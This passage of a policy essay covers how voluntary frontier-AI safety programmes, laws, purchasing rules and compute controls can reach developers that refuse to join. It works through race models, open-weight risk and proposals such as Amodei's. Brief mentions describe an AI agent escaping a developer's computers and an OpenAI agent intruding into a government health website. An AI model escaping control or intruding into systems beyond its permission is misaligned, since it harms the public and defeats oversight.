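Suppose there are two teams, Alder and Dogwood, and each knows how capable the other is. Alder leads by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If Alder chooses safety level s, Dogwood can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − 0.2, which gives Dogwood an expected value of about s − 0.2. Staying behind gives it 0.5s. Dogwood therefore has a reason to overtake when

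s − 0.2 > 0.5s, that is, when s > 0.4

Alder can stay ahead by holding its safety level to 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Alder's lead | Chance of disaster with enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster with enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |

A developer with a comfortable lead has room to be careful, which fits the promise that Time reported from Anthropic. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill, and that teams are less careful the more they know about one another's capabilities. The second finding is awkward for a programme that publishes test scores, because a rival outside the programme would learn how close it is to the leaders.

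Suppose that in the model only the leader, Alder, joins a programme, which holds its safety level at 0.9. Dogwood can now win with a level just below 0.7, so the chance of disaster is about 30%. That is half the 60% chance without the programme, even though the careless team wins. But Alder's expected payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.35 (half of 0.7), so it would be slightly better off leaving.

These results depend on strong assumptions: that one team wins everything, only the winner can cause a disaster, each team chooses its safety level once, and caution always slows a team down. Real developers release AI models repeatedly and sell them alongside their rivals' models. Some customers will pay more for a safer model, and some safety work also makes a model more useful. The results are therefore a better guide to how a close rival changes a developer's incentives than to how likely a disaster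 is.

### How much time a lead provides

A developer that stays out adds less risk for a while if its models trail the frontier. Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

In the five-developer example, suppose the four members' models gain a dangerous ability in January and Dogwood's gain it nine months later. Dogwood adds risk only in the last quarter, so the total risk is about 10% in the first year, then returns to 17% in the second. The nine months are useful if the members spend them fixing vulnerable software or warning governments, but they only postpone Dogwood's risk. If the members hold back development for three months out of caution while Dogwood continues, their nine-month lead shrinks to six.

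The risk lasts longer if Dogwood publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. Users can then remove the guardrails, and Dogwood can't fix faults in copies people have already downloaded. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can change it for every customer at once, or withdraw it. Suppose Dogwood publishes a new model every year, and each one adds a 5% yearly chance of disaster for as long as people use it. Once three models are in use, the yearly chance of disaster is 14% (1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>), even if Dogwood then joins the programme and stops publishing models.

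Publishing a model's weights also has a safety benefit, because outsiders can test the model without the developer's consent. That makes it easier for them to find a dangerous ability, but by the time they find one, it may be too late to take the model back.

One careful developer can't do much to give the rest of the world more time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of 2 to 3 days later, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The small effect makes sense given that Anthropic postponed one training run, kept the rest of its research going, and couldn't bind anyone else.

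Anthropic's other measure looks more effective in the same modelling because it causes a delay with each new model instead of a single delay. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. If that rule stayed in place throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of the research would come about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. For this longer wait, the group generously assumed a start in January 2027 and a rule that covers every small improvement. All these estimated delays are medians of very wide ranges.

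The AI Futures Project wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, so a low estimate for a voluntary delay suits its argument. The estimate also leaves out the delay's purpose, which Anthropic says is to protect its model's weights from theft and improve alignment. Both could make Anthropic itself safer. In the five-developer example, if one member halves its risk from 2% to 1%, the total risk falls by a little under one percentage point. Better security may reduce the total by more than that, because a thief who copies a member's model becomes a new outsider with a frontier model and no obligations.

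Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic's own documents record the original date and the delay.

Lifland also argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, so international coordination is probably necessary. Amodei is more optimistic about what careful developers can achieve, and considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. If Lifland is right, a programme that every American developer joined would still leave out a large Chinese developer.

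### What members can do for everyone

The calculations so far leave Dogwood's risk at 10% whatever the members do, which is too pessimistic. When members publish a good test, Dogwood can use it. When they find a flaw in a web browser and its maker fixes it, people who install the update are protected from attacks through that flaw, whichever company's model the attacker uses. Hirshleifer called goods like these best-shot goods, because the best single effort determines what everybody gets.

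Suppose the members' published work lowers Dogwood's risk from 10% to 7%. The total then falls from 17% to 14%, a substantial gain from a company that never joined. But this wouldn't make up for members relaxing their own precautions. If each member's risk rose from 2% to 4%, Dogwood's would have to fall to about 2.3% to keep the total at 17%.

Members can also raise expectations through recruitment. Amodei says that when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the wider effect a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best when the company setting the example is also the leader.

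That is one executive's account of his own strategy, but it has some outside support. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that OpenAI made a similar commitment after Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, though neither company has delivered quite the access it promised. In a stronger example from GovAI, developers' voluntary safety frameworks became a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act, and those laws can bind a company that would never have joined a programme.

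thezvi's main objection is that a safety leader has to stay near the front, and by doing so makes its rivals hurry. They may copy its evaluators and also its speed. Amodei acknowledges this tension. Whether the strategy makes the world safer depends on which of the two rivals copy more, and nobody has measured that.

Members also have a financial incentive to let others do the work that protects best against outsiders. Trout lists the spillovers from safety research among the reasons developers do too little of it, since the company that pays up front shares the benefits with its competitors. A programme can help by charging every member a share of the cost.

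### The example of DNA synthesis

For years, voluntary safety screening has covered only some of the companies that make DNA to order. Researchers send these companies a genetic sequence and receive the physical DNA. Because some sequences come from dangerous organisms, a group of suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members compare orders with a database of sequences of concern and check that customers are legitimate.

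The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, which is high for a voluntary programme. If dangerous orders were spread evenly across suppliers and members caught 95% of those they received, the programme would stop 76% of all dangerous orders. But somebody who means harm doesn't choose a supplier at random, so the true figure could be much lower, and we can't work out how much lower from the 80%. Outsiders would also have trouble checking the consortium's estimate.

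Members have to pay specialists to review suspicious orders by hand, and as DNA gets cheaper, that work makes up a larger share of the price. A supplier that skips the checks can charge less and deliver sooner.

Screening is still worthwhile at 80% coverage. It can stop careless orders and unsophisticated attempts, and it gives suppliers a reason to contact the authorities when an order looks suspicious. Governments also saw that suppliers could screen and stay in business. The US government issued screening guidance in 2010, and in 2024 it published a framework linking federal research money to using suppliers that screen, though the next administration ordered a revision.

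The case for partial coverage is stronger for DNA than for AI. A person who obtains dangerous DNA still needs skill and equipment to do harm with it, so screening is only one of several barriers, whereas a capable AI model could supply some of the missing skill. A DNA supplier also has to make and ship every order, so once it joins the consortium it can check every order from then on. An AI developer that has already published its model's weights can protect people only from its future models.

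## Ways to bring in non-participants or protect against them

If a large developer such as Dogwood stays out of a programme, the programme's members, lawmakers, and Dogwood's customers and suppliers can each respond. Private remedies are quicker than laws, but Dogwood can refuse or avoid most of them.

### Promises that bind once rivals join

A developer can promise to do something costly on condition that named rivals do it too. Suppose Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood each send a signed contract to an independent trustee, and the contracts take effect only when all four have arrived. No company risks holding back alone, and Dogwood knows that its signature would also bind its three rivals.

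In June, Anthropic made a looser promise of this kind, saying it would expect to pause if its rivals verifiably did. According to Fudan University's account of the statement, developers in several countries would have to begin the pause together, and it would have to be effectively verified. Anthropic planned to discuss the options with officials, scientists, civil society groups and competitors.

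The trustee can easily check whether a company has signed, but not whether it has stopped training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure hardware for AI chips that could help. A developer could commit its chips to a set of rules for a fixed time, prove to others that it had done so, and be unable to back out early. Each developer would also promise to renew well before its commitment expired. If commitments lasted a year and renewals were due three months before the end, rivals would have three months' warning that a developer planned to leave.

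Such methods are not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that checking whether developers follow an approved safety plan would, in the near term, probably require a lot of access, such as inspectors reading the developers' code. A conditional promise to run common tests before release is much easier to verify, so it could take effect years earlier than a promise to pause training.

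If an agreement takes effect only when every named developer joins, one refusal can block it. If five rivals each have an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance that all five join is only 33% (0.8<sup>5</sup>). If any four are enough, it rises to 74%. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests a pledge for employees that has the same weakness. Signatories would stop work on making models more capable for a set number of months, but only if a minimum number of employees at *each* frontier developer signed. If too few signed at one company, the pledge would not take effect, even with thousands of signatures at four others.

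The companies could instead agree to start common tests once four of them have joined and to pause only once all five have, provided the law allows them to agree on a pause. They should also set a deadline for joining, because without one a developer can keep taking credit for a promise it never expects to have to keep.

### Easier terms for smaller and open-weight developers

A programme can also make joining less demanding. It might have an entry tier for developers that publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, a middle tier for those that also run the common tests, and full membership, with a vote on the criteria, for those that also accept an external audit. xAI took on a partial membership of this kind when it signed only the safety chapter of the EU code, and it is committed to more than Meta, which refused to sign.

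Smaller developers may need money as well. If six large members each paid $2 million a year into a fund, the fund could cover 20 basic audits a year at $600,000 each. An independent trustee should distribute the money, or the recipients may hesitate to criticise the companies that contribute it.

Developers of open models also need rules they can follow. They can't cut off a dangerous user, but before they publish the weights, they can test the model with its guardrails removed, since someone who downloads it might use it that way. They can also give it to a small group of testers first.

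The main danger of tiers is that Dogwood joins the cheapest one and advertises itself as a member. The programme can prevent this by basing each developer's tier on what its models can do, so that any developer with a model above the capability threshold must meet the full requirements. Financial help can then depend on revenue. None of this would do much to persuade Meta to join, since it can easily afford the tests and opposes common standards for other reasons.

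### Testing a non-member's models

A programme can test a non-participating developer's publicly available models without the developer's consent. An independent tester can buy access to a model, or download it if it is open, and publish the results alongside those of participating developers. If the model helps with hacking when competitors' models refuse, customers and journalists could then ask the developer why.

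Comparing models can mislead if testers have different access to each. Suppose Alder gives testers a version of its model without guardrails, and it completes 45% of a set of hacking tasks. Dogwood's model could complete 60%, but the public version refuses two-thirds of those, so the testers record 20%. Dogwood's model would look much less dangerous than Alder's, although someone who stole it could do more with it. Testers should therefore compare safeguards using the public version of every model, and compare maximum capability only where they have the same access to each.

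Dogwood could also close the tester's account or argue that the tests break its terms of use. The tester is in a stronger position if it publishes its methods and lets Dogwood respond, and stronger still if it doesn't work for Dogwood's competitors. If the tester finds a serious flaw, it should give Dogwood time to fix it before publishing the details.

Public testing also comes late. The tester can't test a model that Dogwood uses only internally, and an agent might escape from Dogwood's own computers months before the public could buy access to it. Public testing is therefore much better at exposing weak safeguards than at preventing accidents during development.

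### Conditions set by customers and suppliers

Governments and large companies can refuse to buy models that haven't passed common tests. Suppose Dogwood, a large developer that has stayed out, makes $100 million a year in profit from government agencies and banks, and joining would cost it $150 million a year. It would rather lose those customers than join. If hospitals and insurers adopted the same rule and raised the profit at stake to $250 million a year, it would do better to join.

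The US government already buys cloud services in roughly this way. Since 2011, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program has set common security requirements for services that handle federal data. An independent assessor examines each service, and agencies can reuse the result. But approval has often taken a year or more, which is hard on small suppliers. A purchasing rule for AI would be fairer if it accepted equivalent evidence from developers that had not joined the programme, because the buyer needs a safe model whether or not its developer is a member.

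Purchasing rules have little effect on a developer that earns its money from advertising or gives its models away. They also weaken when a buyer badly wants a particular model. If Dogwood's model is the best at finding software flaws, a defence ministry may grant itself an exception.

Cloud providers could impose conditions before training begins. If a customer rents enough computing power to train a frontier model, the contract might require it to run certain tests and report serious incidents. Dogwood would then have to comply, find another provider or build its own data centres. Meta and SpaceX already have their own, so this would work mainly on smaller developers.

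The providers also have conflicts of interest. Google develops frontier models, Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. If Google refused to provide computing power to Dogwood on safety grounds, it would also weaken a competitor. If the three providers agreed to refuse, their agreement could be an illegal boycott. An outside body should decide whether a customer meets the conditions, and each provider should decide separately whether to require them.

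Governments could also restrict access to chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only developers that submit to oversight should be allowed to accumulate the chips needed for frontier training. He points out that many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, which makes the supply easier to control than that of nuclear materials. Even Meta would find this restriction hard to avoid, but it would require a law. It would also become less effective if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with far fewer chips.

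### Laws that cover everyone above a threshold

A law can bind developers that refuse to join voluntary standards. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the broadly similar laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed for frontier developers. Illinois's is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The EU's AI Act has applied to frontier models for longer, but the European Commission gained its main enforcement powers over them only in August 2026. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the plans Australia announced in November.

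| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
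| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, and an independent audit every year from 2028 | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based; stricter duties for models with systemic risk | For models with systemic risk: evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model |
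| Australia's proposal of 10 November 2026 | Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia; no threshold yet | Security controls, risk management, independent evaluation, rapid incident reports and published frameworks | "Significant penalties", not yet specified |

Staying out of SAFA doesn't exempt a frontier developer of Meta's size from any of these laws, but a developer with little revenue may avoid the main duties of the state laws, even if it publishes a very capable model for free.

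The penalties differ greatly. Suppose Dogwood has worldwide revenue of $40 billion and would lose $1 billion by delaying a dangerous model for three months. A $1 million fine would barely affect its decision. The maximum European fine would be $1.2 billion, which could deter Dogwood if it thought the chance of paying in full was at least 83%. The power to take a model off the market probably matters more than either fine.

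The state laws share a weakness with the Seoul commitments because they also let developers write their own frameworks. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. thezvi sees this as evidence that a company will hand in one document for the law and use another "for real", and doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. Illinois's audits may help, but they will have the same weakness as the accord if auditors only check each company against its own framework.

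Australia is considering new requirements after an OpenAI agent intruded into a government health website. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation, although the government hasn't said how thorough it would be. Piper Alderman notes that the announcement also doesn't limit how the authorities may use what a company discloses about an incident. Without a limit, a company may report as little as it can, but too broad a limit could protect careless companies.

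Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have negotiated a frontier safety bill that would override state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Overriding them is worthwhile only if the federal duties are at least as strong as the state duties they displace. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed federal framework covered the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors it would need.

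### What a voluntary programme can add to the law

None of the laws in the table specifies how many attempts a tester should make at a hacking task, or what score should stop a release. A voluntary programme could set these details and change them every few months. It could also start in areas that the law doesn't yet cover. The White House commitments of 2023 had this purpose. According to Wang and colleagues, the companies meant to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

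Its criteria could then become legal requirements in several ways:

- SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it takes account of industry-consensus best practices. If most developers adopted SAFA's threshold for biological weapons, Dogwood would have to explain to California how it had dealt with it.
- European standards bodies could include the tests in a formal standard, and the law would presume that a developer following that standard met the duties it covers.
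- Illinois could accept auditors whom SAFA had certified, if the state also supervised the certification.
- Courts could treat the criteria as evidence of what a careful developer does.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests a stronger incentive. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Certification would be optional, but certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

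If Dogwood expected to pay $50 million a year in such lawsuits and certification cost $20 million, it would have a good reason to join. But the people harmed would lose their claims, and Dogwood would have less reason to take precautions the certificate didn't require. A smaller benefit, such as faster government purchasing, would be safer until certifiers have shown they can tell careful developers from careless ones.

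All these routes could turn a threshold written by SAFA's founders into a legal duty for competitors that had no say in it. Before a government adopts a programme's criteria, it should publish them for comment and have people outside the industry review the evidence.

### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In November, Amodei proposed a federal law that would turn much of what Anthropic does voluntarily into a duty for all frontier developers. He welcomes voluntary action, but VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his view that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". The law would have five parts:

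1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers with a government licence, would test the models. The government could block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
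4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. The government could block training or deployment when a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds and its safeguards had not kept up.

Dogwood would have to admit evaluators it had previously turned away, and the tests would cover models it had never released. Amodei also wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the law.

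Some critics think this is too weak. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Lifland supports most of Amodei's measures but would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research than wait for a model to cross a capability threshold. He worries that nobody can yet assess these risks precisely, so decisions to block a model would involve disputed judgements. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own. A limit on computing power would be easier to check but would also slow harmless research.

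### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that these companies can absorb the fixed costs, while businesses that make many small custom models can't. AI Central similarly argues that if Congress turned the four layers of the White House accord into law, the signatories would already comply, while smaller and open-weight developers would have to build the whole structure from scratch.

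Fixed costs favour large companies, but a revenue threshold largely solves this. If a requirement cost $10 million a year and applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million, each would pay less than 2% of its revenue. Amodei's proposals also concern frontier models, so a company that adapts a small model for a bank would probably fall outside them.

VandeHei and Allen mention a different reply, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their guardrails. This is true, but it makes the charge of capture harder to answer, because it supports covering the companies that the threshold exempts. The best compromise is to exempt developers whose models are weak and use public money to test the models of the few small developers that build stronger ones.

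Sacks has also objected to mandatory tests before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article about Sacks, quotes him calling the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle licensing offices known for their queues. Queues are a realistic worry. If an agency could test ten models a year and developers submitted 15, ten models would be waiting after two years, and a new one would wait a year. Licensed private testers would add capacity, as Amodei proposes. A deadline would also help, but if developers could release models whenever the agency missed it, underfunding the agency would be an easy way to defeat the law.

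Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries more about the regulator. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he objects that Amodei writes at length about how to align AI but not about how to align the officials who could shut it down. This is somewhat unfair, since Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. But that process is only a principle so far. A bill would need to require published reasons, allow quick appeals and limit how long an emergency order can last.

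Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning that race and shouldn't set its pace. Anthropic could gain from a law that slowed its closest competitors. But it would also bear much of the burden of the waiting period, because Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that goes into its systems. Anthropic's motives are a reason to examine each clause closely and to let others write the thresholds, but they don't show that the clauses are bad.

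### The case for staying voluntary

Developers can change a shared test in weeks. A contributor to a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog says a federal rule usually takes 12 to 24 months to write, after which companies can sue and a single judge can suspend it. A new statute would first have to get through several committees and, if contested, win 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats take control of Congress in January and may get help from some Republicans, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), but Trump still prefers companies to police themselves.

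Laws can also be out of date by the time they enter into force. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but it did not enter into force until August 2024. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's drafters assumed a system's risks would stay fairly stable after release, an assumption that fits agents poorly. It adds that overseeing agents requires deep technical expertise that governments currently struggle to pay for. Companies have more of that expertise and are the first to see failures.

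Writing an immature test into law could do damage. If Congress had required developers to report scores on ExploitBench, OpenAI's Astra would have reached the maximum, and regulators could not have used the scores to distinguish it from a later model twice as capable. Developers would also have had a reason to keep improving at the required test instead of looking for new dangers.

These are good reasons to keep test questions and pass marks out of statutes, but much weaker reasons to have no statute, because Congress could require independent tests and incident reports and let an expert body update the methods. Australia's proposal takes this approach by requiring companies to respond as standards change. The expert body would need members from outside the industry, because Gardhouse and colleagues warn that heavy industry involvement in writing standards can weaken the law's requirements.

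Waiting is also risky. *Radical Optionality* describes a dilemma between acting too early, with poor information, and acting too late to govern the technology well. Incident reports and access for evaluators are sensible early steps because they would give lawmakers better information and are easy to revise. A power to block models is harder to design, but if Congress creates it only after a disaster, it will come too late to prevent that disaster.

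### Developers in other countries

A country's main way to regulate a foreign developer is to set conditions for selling there. The EU AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever those companies are based, and Australia plans something similar.

How well conditions on market access work depends on the size of the market. Suppose Australian customers provide 2% of Dogwood's $10 billion in revenue, or $200 million. Dogwood would probably accept tests that cost $50 million. If Australia demanded a worldwide delay that cost $1 billion, Dogwood would leave the Australian market, and Australians would still face attacks from people using its models elsewhere. Europe can demand more because its market is larger. But these conditions give a country little leverage over a foreign developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing there.

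The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* identifies two main proposals for dealing with Chinese developers: slowing them down or making a deal with their government. Amodei wants both. According to InfoCom, he would slow them down by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, ending remote access from China to data centres, and acting against companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. The deal would ban certain uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons, require tests before release, and limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI.

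Export controls might make China less willing to cooperate, but they also let the United States offer access to chips in return for cooperation. Under Belfield's plan, an international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and only certified countries could import advanced chips. The offer would lose value as China made more of its own chips, and Belfield accepts that such institutions might take years or decades to build.

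International efforts are at a much earlier stage as of December 2026. In its September talks with China, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter, now has 1,386 signatures. It asks the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace of AI, but nobody has finished building them.

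Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to form a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to outline his ideas at the group's meeting in Florida later in December, The National reported. On 4 December King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles, which call on developers and the businesses that use their models to share responsibility for foreseeable harm. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended, but the principles are voluntary and are not intended to shape future regulation.
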